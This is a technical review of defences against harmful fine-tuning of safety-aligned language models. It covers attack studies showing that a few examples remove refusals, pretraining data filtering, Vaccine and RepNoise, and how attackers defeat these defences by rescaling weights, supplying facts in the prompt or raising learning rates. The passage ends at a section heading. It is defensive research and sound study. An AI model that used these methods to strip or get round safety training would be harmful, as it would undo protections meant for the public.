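# Defences against harmful fine-tuning of safety-aligned language models, compared by strategy family

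## How fine-tuning removes safety behaviour, and where a defence can act

Harmful fine-tuning is further training that makes a safety-aligned language model comply with harmful requests. A safety-aligned model is one that its developer has trained to refuse such requests while still helping with other requests. Some people fine-tune a model to remove its refusals, while others remove them by accident when they train the model to sort reviews or answer customers' questions. Since 2023 researchers have proposed several dozen defences, which differ mainly in whether they act on the text the model first learns from, its safety training, the later fine-tuning run, or the resulting model.

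### How a model comes to refuse, and how people retrain it

A language model first learns its weights, the numbers that determine its output, in pretraining. The developer trains the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. Some of that text is harmful, and the model learns from that too.

After pretraining, the developer aligns the model for safety by training it on sample conversations that include refusals, or by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences between answers as the training signal. In their survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) call the result "a delicate veil" over what the model learned in pretraining. The attack results fit this metaphor fairly well, though it is not itself a finding.

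Supervised fine-tuning is the usual way to adapt a finished model to a particular job. The user collects pairs of inputs and target answers, and training adjusts the weights until the target answers become likely. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write this as a search for the change in weights Δθ that minimises

Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

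where θ stands for the aligned weights, sᵢ for the standing instructions in example i, uᵢ for the user's message and aᵢ for the target answer. No term in this sum concerns refusals. If moving the weights that produce refusals helps to fit the new answers, training will move them.

Updating every weight of a large model is expensive. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA learns a correction BA, where B has 4,096 rows and, say, 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. That leaves 65,536 numbers to train, or 0.4% of the original, which makes fine-tuning less expensive for attackers as well as legitimate users. Microsoft uses LoRA in its Foundry platform, according to its *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, and Google Cloud uses it for reinforcement-learning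 tuning of its Gemini models.

### The attack studies of October 2023

According to Huang and colleagues' dates, four groups published attacks of this kind in October 2023, two of them using LoRA. The first was *Shadow Alignment* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), published on 4 October. The team fine-tuned eight open-weight chat models from five organisations on 100 pairs of harmful questions and answers, which took about an hour on one graphics processor. The models stopped refusing but kept their general usefulness. To rule out memorising, the team measured refusals on 200 questions from three categories of harm absent from the fine-tuning data. The training examples were single exchanges in English, but the effect carried over to longer conversations and to other languages, including French and Chinese, so the models had lost a general habit of refusing rather than just learned 100 forbidden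 answers.

Qi and colleagues followed a day later with a study of one closed model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and one open-weight model, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They wrote 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories taken from the two companies' usage policies, and had GPT-4 grade each answer from 1 to 5 (most harmful). Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers graded 5.

| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before → after |
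|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples that teach obedience, with no harmful content (worst run) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca, a public instruction-following dataset | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, another such dataset | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The ten-example attack cost less than 20 US cents on GPT-3.5 Turbo and needed five weight updates on Llama. Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training of that period made only fairly superficial changes to a model, and these figures strongly support that conclusion.

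The two bottom rows matter at least as much for the design of defences. Those runs involved no harmful intent, and the Llama runs used the officially recommended settings. Larger learning rates (bigger steps per update) and smaller batches (fewer examples per update) generally made the damage worse. Qi and colleagues offered two explanations without deciding between them. Training on new material may overwrite old behaviour (catastrophic forgetting). Or helpfulness and refusal may conflict, so that training on a dataset in which every request gets an obliging answer makes the model more likely to comply with any request. Either way, a filter that catches every harmful example would not prevent all of the damage.

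Both models are old now, and providers have since added filters that block the plainest versions of the attack, but the vulnerability remains. Huang and colleagues list new attacks up to October 2025, including some that use reinforcement learning and others that disguise the data to get past the filters. They also cite work in which larger models were more susceptible than smaller ones.

### Two losses that move in opposite directions

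Huang and colleagues used two quantities to track what changes inside the model as fine-tuning removes its safety behaviour. Alignment loss is the model's error on harmful questions paired with safe answers, and a low value means that the model still refuses. Harmful loss is its error on harmful questions paired with harmful answers, and a low value means that it has learned to comply.

They started with the version of Llama-2-7B that Meta had not safety-trained and aligned it themselves, because they needed the exact alignment examples to measure the loss on them. The alignment set held 1,000 items from BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful questions with both safe and harmful answers. They then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 more examples. Most came from SST2, a task of labelling film reviews as positive or negative, and a varying share p were harmful.

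As p rose, alignment loss increased and the model's internal representations of the alignment examples drifted further from where they had been. Huang and colleagues describe this as forgetting. In a second experiment, they tracked harmful loss step by step and found that training on harmful data reduced it on both the training examples and harmful examples the model had never seen. They call this the "revitalization" of harmful knowledge because they think the model learned it in pretraining and alignment only hid it. Accuracy on the film reviews hardly changed with p, so a provider who checked only whether the customer's task had worked would not notice the problem.

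Fine-tuning on film reviews alone barely affected the model's harmfulness, which seems to contradict Qi and colleagues' results with Alpaca and Dolly. The task and the learning rate probably explain the difference. Labelling reviews is a narrow task with one-word answers, whereas Alpaca and Dolly train the model to follow all sorts of instructions. Huang and colleagues also chose a small learning rate, partly because it kept harmfulness from rising much, so the small effect is partly a result of their set-up. It doesn't show that benign data is safe.

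Alignment loss and harmful loss need not move together, so defenders can target either one. They can try to keep alignment loss low, so that refusals survive the new training, or keep harmful loss high, so that the model has nothing harmful to relearn or learns it only with difficulty. Huang and colleagues describe two ideal outcomes. In the first, the model fits every harmful example in the training set but still refuses all other harmful questions; they knew of no successful attempt at this. In the second, the harmful examples are untrainable, and their loss stays high however long the attacker trains. Several defences aim for this second outcome. The evidence for this scheme is limited to one model with 7 billion parameters and one main source of harmful data, and Huang and colleagues describe representation drift and the fall in harmful loss only as plausible reasons for the loss of safety.

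### Who controls the training run

Who runs the fine-tuning determines which of these targets a defender can pursue. In a fine-tuning service, a customer uploads data and the provider trains its own model on it. The customer then uses the fine-tuned model over the internet, while the weights stay with the provider. Microsoft tells customers that they cannot download the fine-tuned version of most of its hosted models.

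This lets the provider intervene at several points. Before training, it can inspect the data. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes an automatic check for violent, sexual, hateful and self-harm content, and jobs fail if their data exceeds the set severity. During training, the provider can mix in refusal examples or limit how far the weights move, because it chooses the training algorithm. After training, it can test the model. Microsoft simulates conversations with the model and blocks deployment if too many answers are harmful.

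A provider could repeat the full safety training after every fine-tuning job. According to Huang and colleagues, providers do not usually consider this because training on the large alignment set again for each customer would be expensive and might make the model worse at the task the customer paid for.

In the survey's threat model, the customer controls only the data. Qi and colleagues had little more control when they attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo, as they could otherwise set only the number of passes through the data. But Microsoft also lets customers adjust the learning rate and batch size, and changing these settings worsened the accidental damage in Qi and colleagues' experiments. A defence tested at one learning rate may therefore be used at others in a real service.

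The developer of an open-weight model loses control of it at release. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), an analysis of defences for released models, assumes an attacker who has the weights and chooses the data, the objective, the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights), the learning rate and the number of updates. The owner of a closed model would be in the same position if its weights were stolen. *TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on model safeguards, concludes that the developer cannot enforce any defence during or after fine-tuning, so any protection must already be in the weights.

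Later defences can still help with open-weight models when the user wants to keep the refusals. A company that downloads a model can choose to apply them, and Qi and colleagues suggested that the open-source community build training software that mixes in safety data by default. These measures do not stop someone who wants to remove the refusals.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues from the same attack studies that restricting open weights is misdirected, because commercial models with fine-tuning access are also vulnerable. Those models are vulnerable, but the argument leaves out that the owner of a fine-tuning service can reject the data, change the training or withhold the resulting model, while the publisher of open weights can do none of these.

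### The shrinking market for fine-tuning services

Much of the defence literature uses OpenAI's fine-tuning service as its standard example, but OpenAI is phasing the service out. According to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI announced the change on 7 May 2026 and closed self-serve fine-tuning that day to organisations that had never used it. On 2 July it also excluded those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027, and models they have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models. The notice gives no reason for the change, so it is not evidence that OpenAI found the safety problem unmanageable.

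Other large services still offer fine-tuning. Google Cloud offers supervised, preference-based and reinforcement-learning tuning for Gemini. In May 2026 Microsoft listed GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 family, o4-mini and open-weight models from Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and OpenAI as tunable, with GPT-5 in a private preview. That list has probably changed, because Microsoft had scheduled the GPT-4.1 base models for retirement on 14 October. In July, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed Amazon's Nova models, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and several Llama models. AWS had also announced reinforcement fine-tuning for open-weight models from OpenAI and Alibaba in a product notice of 17 February 2026.

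Defences that need a provider's control can still be used on hosted fine-tuning services. But many of the models these services offer are open-weight, so a customer the host rejects can download the same weights and train them elsewhere. In those cases, the host's checks protect the service more than the model.

### What counts as a successful defence

Huang and colleagues require a defence to keep the model's harmfulness low after enough fine-tuning on the user's data (resistance) and to let the fine-tuned model do the user's task about as well as it would without the defence (stability).

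These terms come from *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati and colleagues, 2024), which defines them more finely and focuses mainly on open weights. Let f measure harmfulness, φ be the highest level the defender will accept, and M*ₜ be the defended model after t steps of harmful training. Strong resistance requires f(M*ₜ) ≤ φ for every t, however large. Weak resistance requires this only up to some number of steps, which the defender tries to raise beyond the attacker's budget. Rosati and colleagues recommend setting φ to the harmfulness of the original safety-trained model before any attack. In their view, a model isn't really defended if it merely ends up less harmful than an undefended one would have.

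"Stability" means different things in the two papers. Rosati and colleagues use it for general ability before anyone fine-tunes the model, meaning that the defended model should match the original on harmless tasks. The survey's stability is closer to their separate condition, trainability, which requires that the model can still learn a new harmless task in about the same number of steps. A model that nobody could train on anything would resist harmful fine-tuning perfectly and keep its general ability, but it would be worthless in a fine-tuning service. Rosati and colleagues treat trainability as optional, but they warn that without it people with harmless aims would feel pressure to undo the defence. Their remaining condition, generalisation, requires the defence to hold against harmful data that the defender never saw, preferably including other types of harm.

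Two metrics correspond to the survey's requirements. The harmful score is the share of answers to harmful test questions that a judge marks as harmful. Fine-tune accuracy is performance on the user's task, such as the share of school mathematics problems with a correct final answer. Both are still in use. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports a harmful score and downstream accuracy, and measures general ability separately.

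Harmfulness scores from different papers are not directly comparable. Some teams use a moderation model to flag harmful answers, others use GPT-4 to grade answers on a five-point scale, and a few search the text for set phrases. Qi and colleagues' harmfulness rate counts only answers with the worst grade, so it is stricter than the share of flagged answers. A broken model that outputs gibberish can also get a low score. *A Few Steps Further* counts that as a success for the defender, on the grounds that the attacker wants a model that is both compliant and capable, but it would be a failure for a service with paying customers.

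### The families of defence by stage

Huang and colleagues' survey sorts defences by when they act: pretraining, alignment, fine-tuning, or after fine-tuning. *Surgery* (2026), which proposes a fine-tuning-stage defence, uses the same four stages. *TamperBench* leaves out pretraining, for which the survey's selective table has only one entry. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) combines everything before the fine-tuning run into one phase and extends the last phase to include the merging and sharing of fine-tuned weights. The most important boundary for anyone choosing a defence is the release of the weights, and no stage in any of these schemes spans it. The table below keeps the four stages and divides them further by mechanism.

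| Family | Stage | What the defender must control | Possible for open weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering harmful text out of the pretraining data | Pretraining | The pretraining corpus | Yes |
| Training against simulated attacks | Alignment | The safety training, and usually a stock of harmful examples | Yes |
| Making harmful fine-tuning slow or self-defeating | Alignment | The weights before release | Yes |
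| Changing the fine-tuning method | Fine-tuning | The training algorithm or the prompts | Only if the person fine-tuning cooperates |
| Screening the data and auditing the result | Before and after the fine-tuning run | The uploaded data and the decision to deploy | Only if the person fine-tuning cooperates |
| Repairing the model | After fine-tuning | The fine-tuned weights | Only if the person fine-tuning cooperates |

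A "yes" in the last column means only that the developer can build the defence in before release. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* that such built-in protection weakened substantially when the attacker changed the harmful data, the training method or the starting weights.

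## Filtering harmful material out of the pretraining data

Filtering is the earliest of the defences that can survive the release of a model's weights. The developer removes dangerous text from the pretraining corpus, so the model never learns what that text contained. Huang and colleagues think that harmful fine-tuning mostly brings back knowledge that safety training had hidden. A filtered model should have no such knowledge to bring back, so the attacker would have to teach it the subject. That ought to take more data and training than getting answers from a model that already knows it.

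### The Deep Ignorance filter

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford ran the main test of this idea. They wanted a model that knew little about biological weapons but was otherwise normal. As a stand-in for dangerous information, they used harmless facts about virology and laboratory technique that are close to weapons work. WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test, measures this kind of knowledge.

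Their filter had two stages. First, a language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers on the unwanted topics to build a blocklist, which contained 6,178 terms after refinement. About 92% of pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in the corpus without further checks. The rest could go to a second stage, where a small text classifier scored each document and the team discarded those above a threshold. On a labelled test set, the blocklist alone caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. The team accepted this because they worried more about missing harmful documents than about losing harmless ones.

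Of the two main filters, the strong one skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist flagged, which was 8.4% of pretraining documents. The weak one did the same for most of the training but used the classifier in the annealing phase, a final stretch of training on better-quality text. Every model, including the unfiltered one, had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens.

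Filtering added only 0.83% to the computation needed to train one model, even with both stages applied throughout. Testing a filter is expensive, though, because each test requires training a new model from scratch. The compute contract for the project's pretraining runs came to $476,000.

A model can score above chance on a multiple-choice test without knowing the subject, which makes it hard to measure what filtering kept it from learning. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. They also made a cloze version, in which the model is never shown the options together and is scored on which answer it assigns the highest probability.

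| Training data | WMDP-Bio, shortcuts removed | WMDP-Bio, cloze | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

Filtering reduced the models' accuracy on the cloze questions to about chance. Their accuracy on the multiple-choice questions stayed some way above chance, perhaps because they could still rule out implausible options. Filtering hardly changed general ability. The weak filter's higher average comes mostly from one reading test, LAMBADA, so it is weak evidence that filtering improves a model. The models were also fairly weak by 2025 standards, and the team stopped training once the unfiltered one passed 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test.

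### Putting the knowledge back by fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues attacked each model by fine-tuning it on 24,453 biology papers, including those the WMDP-Bio questions were based on. They made two passes over the papers, which came to about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They repeated this four times, twice updating all the weights and twice using LoRA.

The first comparison model was the unfiltered model with Circuit-Breaking, a defence applied after pretraining. Circuit-Breaking trains small LoRA adapters to keep the model's internal activity on harmless text unchanged and to turn its activity on harmful text in a direction unrelated to the original one. A second comparison model added latent adversarial training, which trains the model while an adversary disturbs its internal activity to provoke bad answers. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning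 as the models with these post-training defences.

The difference was even clearer when the team fine-tuned the models on harmless Wikipedia text. Circuit-Breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on the biology questions did not change. A company that adapts a filtered model is therefore unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident. By contrast, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data could weaken a model's refusals.

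The longest attack ended at 10,000 steps, so the result doesn't show that the models would not have learned the filtered material with more training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, interpret the same result as the cost of recovering the lost performance, which they put at under $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very much, since anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They expect data to be harder to get than computing. Building the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and dangerous material may be even harder to assemble.

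This argument is reasonable for some subjects, but the developer filtered public web text and published papers, so an attacker could in principle run a similar filter over the same sources and keep what the developer removed. Filtering gives the most protection when the removed material is rare or restricted, or when only an expert could recognise it.

### Supplying the information in the prompt

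A model that doesn't know a fact can still use it once someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues tested filtered models on 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, giving them either the question alone (closed-book) or the question with the abstract that contained the answer (open-book). The models did well on the open-book version, so a search tool could undo much of the benefit of filtering wherever the information is easy to find. The team note that in such cases a person could use the search tool directly, and the model would add little.

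Models with both filtering and Circuit-Breaking failed the open-book questions that models with filtering alone could answer, because Circuit-Breaking disrupts the processing of the harmful text itself. The combination also held up better when the attacker put sample questions and answers in the prompt or disturbed the model's internal activity, and it may have slightly improved resistance to fine-tuning. But no model withstood fine-tuning followed by open-book questions, an attack that anyone with the weights can carry out.

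The team also tried teaching false biology by having a language model rewrite the papers with errors and mixing the results into the annealing data. This slowed relearning a little on one kind of test, but it often raised the filtered models' scores. The team suspects the fake papers made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

### Missing knowledge and suppressed behaviour

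Filtering removes knowledge from a model but does not train it to refuse. An attacker can still fine-tune a filtered model to attempt any request, but answers that depend on the missing facts will be worse. Evaluating this defence therefore takes both a test of factual accuracy, to detect the protection, and a harmful score that counts willingness to answer, to detect the loss of refusals.

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtering also helps against behaviour that requires no specialised knowledge. They took two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another team, one of them pretrained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, and fine-tuned both on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers. The model trained on filtered data was only slightly more resistant to the fine-tuning, and it was considerably easier to mislead with a few examples in the prompt.

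Their explanation is that knowledge and propensities come from different parts of the data. A precise scientific fact appears in few documents, and a filter can remove most of them. Abuse, or a willingness to go along with a bad request, takes only ordinary language, and examples of it appear throughout the data. The same reasoning implies that filtering would not prevent deception, though they did not test this. The explanation remains a hypothesis, supported by one comparison of small models.

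In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view from a wider set of studies. Removing an entire field of science or engineering seems to provide a durable safeguard, while removing toxic text or a very narrow scientific topic does not. Computer security is an unsettled case because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

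Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested whether a model has to know a dangerous subject in order to refuse questions about it, using medicine as a harmless substitute. They removed either medical words or whole medical documents from the pretraining data, then trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model that had never seen medical words refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and did not refuse noticeably more of the others. The model that had lost whole documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the first model had an easy task because it only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. If so, the result doesn't apply to toxicity, where the words are familiar and only their use is objectionable.

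### Later tests on medicine and proteins

The same study, by Rathi and Radford, also comes closest to an independent replication. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared dropping whole documents with hiding only the medical tokens within them. Hiding tokens removed as much medical ability, with less loss of ability in neighbouring subjects such as biology. At the largest size, the model trained with hidden tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering.

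The filters were less impressive at resisting fine-tuning. Rathi and Radford measured how many medical tokens an attacker needed to make a model match the unfiltered one, both for filtered models and for models treated with RMU, an unlearning method applied after pretraining that scrambles the model's internal representation of a subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing the token filter took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, but undoing the document filter took only 1.5 times as many. The document filter is closer to the method in Deep Ignorance, which reported a more than tenfold advantage over post-training defences.

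*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) found even lower resistance. Its model had about a billion parameters, and document filtering had removed the most medical fifth of its training text. The model matched an unfiltered one after training on 0.1 million tokens of medical papers, about 3,000 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used in their attack. Much of this gap probably arises because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicted medical prose, and a model can learn a field's vocabulary and style long before it can answer exam questions. Their models were also smaller and had far less training. Even with these differences, the result is a reason not to treat the 305 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' attack as the general strength of filtering.

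Glarou and Jaggi propose using some of the removed documents as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. An attacker then needed 2.1 million tokens, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone, and the model lost little general ability. The advantage over filtering alone was threefold at 113 million parameters and grew with model size. Two million tokens is still a small attack, so the method needs testing at the scale of Deep Ignorance before anyone can say how much it adds.

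Results are less encouraging for biology models that work on proteins rather than text. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on protein sequences, with and without those from viruses. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, especially the larger models, and left their predictions for other proteins almost unchanged. But fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance, at a cost of $47 to $79 for models with 3 billion parameters. The cost rose with model size, so it could become an obstacle for much larger models, but nobody has shown this yet. Most viral sequences are public, so attackers would not face the shortage of data that O'Brien and colleagues were counting on.

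### Whether missing information can guarantee resistance

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that even a perfect filter does not guarantee that an attacker will need a long time to restore the capability. Rosati also led the 2024 paper that defined strong and weak resistance.

They define recovery time, τ, as the number of fine-tuning updates an attack needs to bring the harmful loss below a chosen threshold. A certificate is a lower bound on τ calculated from some property of the released model:

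B(γ(θ)) ≤ τ(θ)

Here θ is the released weights, γ is the property and B is the guaranteed number of updates. For filtering, the property is the mutual information between the weights and the excluded harmful dataset, which measures how much information one gives about the other. It is zero when the two are independent, as they are if the filter removed all of that dataset and the dataset was drawn independently of everything else in training.

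The proof relies on the fact that different weights can produce exactly the same model. In a transformer, the usual architecture of a language model, attention depends on products of two sets of numbers called queries and keys. Multiplying every query by 8 and dividing every key by 8 leaves the products unchanged, so the outputs and the information stay the same too. But plain gradient descent now changes the queries and keys at different effective rates, so the same attack may run faster or slower. Any certificate based on information alone therefore has to hold for the fastest version an attacker can reach.

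A toy model shows how fast that can be. Let the input X be +1 or −1, and let the correct answer be X itself. The model has one weight, a, and outputs aX. At release a = 0, so the output is always zero and reveals nothing about the answer. The attacker's loss is

½(aX − X)² = ½(a − 1)²

because X² = 1. At a = 0 the gradient is −1, so one update with step size 1 moves a to 1, and the model is then right every time. Harmful data need never have touched a before release, so the filter was perfect as well. Zero information is therefore compatible with recovery in a single step, and no certificate based on it alone can promise more than that.

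The toy model recovers quickly because everything except one connection was already in place. Something similar can happen in real models. When Maiwald and colleagues took a protein model trained without viral data and fine-tuned it only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, it closed 63% of its original gap in predicting the effects of viral mutations. The unfiltered model also improved and stayed ahead, but the filtered model had still learned from permitted data part of what the filter was meant to keep out.

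Rosati and colleagues then applied the query-key rescaling to the Deep Ignorance models. They fine-tuned the models for 293 updates on 1,173 WMDP-Bio questions and tested them on 100 others, with three runs per condition.

| Model | Queries multiplied by | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
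| Strong filter | 1 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Strong filter | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rescaling made the filtered model learn faster and the unfiltered one slower, enough that the filtered model overtook the unfiltered one. The researchers suggest from this that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance once the choice of weights is taken into account. The experiment does not support so strong a conclusion, because they compared a sped-up filtered model with an unfiltered model at its original setting and did not report results with both sped up. By their own argument, they should have compared the fastest version of each. They also trained on the quiz questions without removing those that models can answer from the options alone, so some of the improvement may reflect better guessing. O'Brien and colleagues had trained on scientific papers, for over 30 times as many steps.

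In their discussion, Rosati and colleagues more carefully describe the result as a limit on certification rather than on the usefulness of filtering. That reading fits the evidence better. The proof rules out a guarantee based only on missing information, but it does not overturn O'Brien and colleagues' finding that the Deep Ignorance models were slow to relearn under the attacks in their study. That finding does need retesting with rescaled weights, because rescaling takes one pass over the model and requires no data.

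### Use by developers

Several companies already filter pretraining data for safety. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, published by Anthropic in August 2025, Chen, Tucker and colleagues removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and pretrained models from scratch on the rest. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to the random-guessing baseline, and the models kept their useful abilities. Maiwald and colleagues list Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3 among the released models trained on filtered data. In biology, the training data for Evo 2 excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals and plants), and the data for ESM3-open excluded many viral proteins.

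It is hard to tell how well this filtering works. O'Brien and colleagues found that developers who mentioned filtering did not say precisely what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result. A year later, Casper and colleagues made a similar complaint about the documentation for new models. They also cite a report that filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Outsiders don't know how thorough that filter was, so they cannot tell whether the method or its implementation was at fault.

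## Training a model to withstand simulated attacks

Filtering the pretraining data does little to protect refusals, and it can't help a model that has already been trained on the dangerous text. Developers can next intervene at the alignment stage, when the model learns to refuse. Several defences used at this stage try to improve the answers the model will give after someone has tampered with its weights, whereas ordinary safety training improves the answers it gives with its current weights. These defences simulate harmful fine-tuning by damaging the model during safety training, and adjust the weights so that the damage has less effect.

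The developer runs this training only once, and every later fine-tuning job starts from the same hardened model. However, the developer has to guess in advance what an attack will look like.

### Disturbing the model's internal activity

*Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) starts from the finding that harmful fine-tuning shifts the model's internal representations of its alignment examples. Part of an attention layer multiplies an input x by a matrix W. If fine-tuning changes W by ΔW, the output becomes Wx + ΔWx, so later layers receive the original output plus a disturbance, ΔWx. A model that answers safely despite such disturbances should also stay safe after the fine-tuning that causes them.

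Vaccine therefore trains the model against the worst disturbance of a given size:

min over w, max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ, of (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(w, ε; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here w stands for the weights, and (xᵢ, yᵢ) is one of N harmful questions with its safe answer. The disturbance ε has one part, εₗ, for the output of each layer l, and ρ limits its total size. The alignment loss ℓ is the model's error on the safe answer while the disturbance is present. The inner maximisation finds the disturbance that most damages the model's refusals, and the outer minimisation finds weights with which the model still refuses despite that disturbance.

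Solving the inner problem exactly would be slow, so the team treats the loss as a straight line over small distances. The worst disturbance then points along the gradient:

εₗ = ρ gₗ / ‖g‖

where gₗ is the gradient of the loss with respect to layer l's output and ‖g‖ is the length of all the layers' gradients taken together. With two layers of one number each, gradients of 3 and 4 and ρ = 2, the length is 5 and the disturbances are 1.2 and 1.6. Each training step runs the model forwards and backwards twice, once to find the disturbance and once to update the weights with the disturbance in place. On Llama-2-7B this doubled the time per step, from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds, and added about 0.1 GB to the 38 GB of memory that ordinary safety training used.

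Vaccine needs only harmful questions with safe answers, which any developer already has after ordinary safety training. Its effect was modest in tests on Llama-2-7B, which the team fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, mostly film reviews. Compared with ordinary safety training, Vaccine lowered the harmful score from 52.6% to 42.8% when 5% of the examples were harmful, and from 60.0% to 56.6% when 20% were. Accuracy on the fine-tuning task fell by less than two points. Disturbances in random directions reduced accuracy far more than Vaccine's did, for a similar or smaller gain in safety.

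The model behind these figures was never very safe. Even with Vaccine, its harmful score was 43.8% before it was trained on any customer data. The experiment therefore shows a slower decline from a poor starting point, which is weaker evidence than a safe model staying safe would be. In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) tested Vaccine on Meta's safety-trained Llama-2 chat model and found that it clearly reduced the damage only in the weakest of their attacks.

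*Targeted Vaccine* (2024), or T-Vaccine, reduces Vaccine's memory use by perturbing only selected layers. Vaccine has to store activations, gradients and perturbations for every layer. According to Huang and colleagues, T-Vaccine can run on consumer graphics cards such as the RTX 4090. Since Vaccine added little memory in their measurements, a version that fits on such a card must also save some of the memory that ordinary training uses.

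### Turning harmful representations into noise

Vaccine tries to keep alignment loss low. Rosati and colleagues' method, RepNoise, mainly tries to keep harmful loss high. It does not run a simulated attack. Instead it tries to destroy the internal structure that an attack would bring back, which is why *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* puts it in a category of its own. The training loss has three parts:

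ℓ_stability + α ℓ_noise − β ℓ_ascent

The stability term is the model's error on harmless text, which training reduces. The ascent term is the harmful loss with a minus sign, so training increases that loss. The noise term measures how far the model's internal activity on harmful text is from random Gaussian noise, and α and β set the weights of the last two terms. If this activity looked exactly like noise, it would carry no information about the text for later layers to use in building an answer. In practice, the method compares samples from the two distributions layer by layer.

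Most of the defence's protection comes from the noise term. The team attacked Llama-2-7b-Chat with 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples at three learning rates, then used a classifier to score the harmfulness of its answers from 0 to 1. The undefended model ended between 0.47 and 0.74. A model trained without the noise term ended at 0.26 after the weakest attack but at 0.64 or more after the others. With the noise term, the scores stayed between 0.08 and 0.13. General ability hardly changed, and the model could still learn harmless tasks.

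A further experiment suggests that the simpler version failed because raising harmful loss alone changed mostly the last layers, leaving structure in the earlier layers for an attacker to reuse. RepNoise gave no protection when the team kept the first ten layers fixed, while keeping layers 20 to 31 fixed made little difference. These results support the team's view that a defence has to change more than the last layers, but they do not show that the harmful information has gone.

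Rosati and colleagues also show theoretically that, under a simplified model of training, the weights that carry the least information from harmful text into the model's internal activity also make a successful attack least likely. This is a reason to try the method, but it doesn't guarantee protection, because Rosati's later one-weight example shows that recovery from zero information is possible.

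RepNoise needs matched pairs of harmful and safe answers, which makes data collection harder. The choice of harmful data also limits the protection. The defence held against attacks using five types of harm left out of its training, but the training and attack examples all came from the same dataset, BeaverTails. Attacks with harmful questions from another dataset, HEx-PHI, could break it. Training on harmful questions and answers also gave no protection against fine-tuning for toxic text. Higher learning rates and more data could also defeat the method, and an attacker with the weights can choose both, along with the dataset and task.

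### Rehearsing a fine-tuning run

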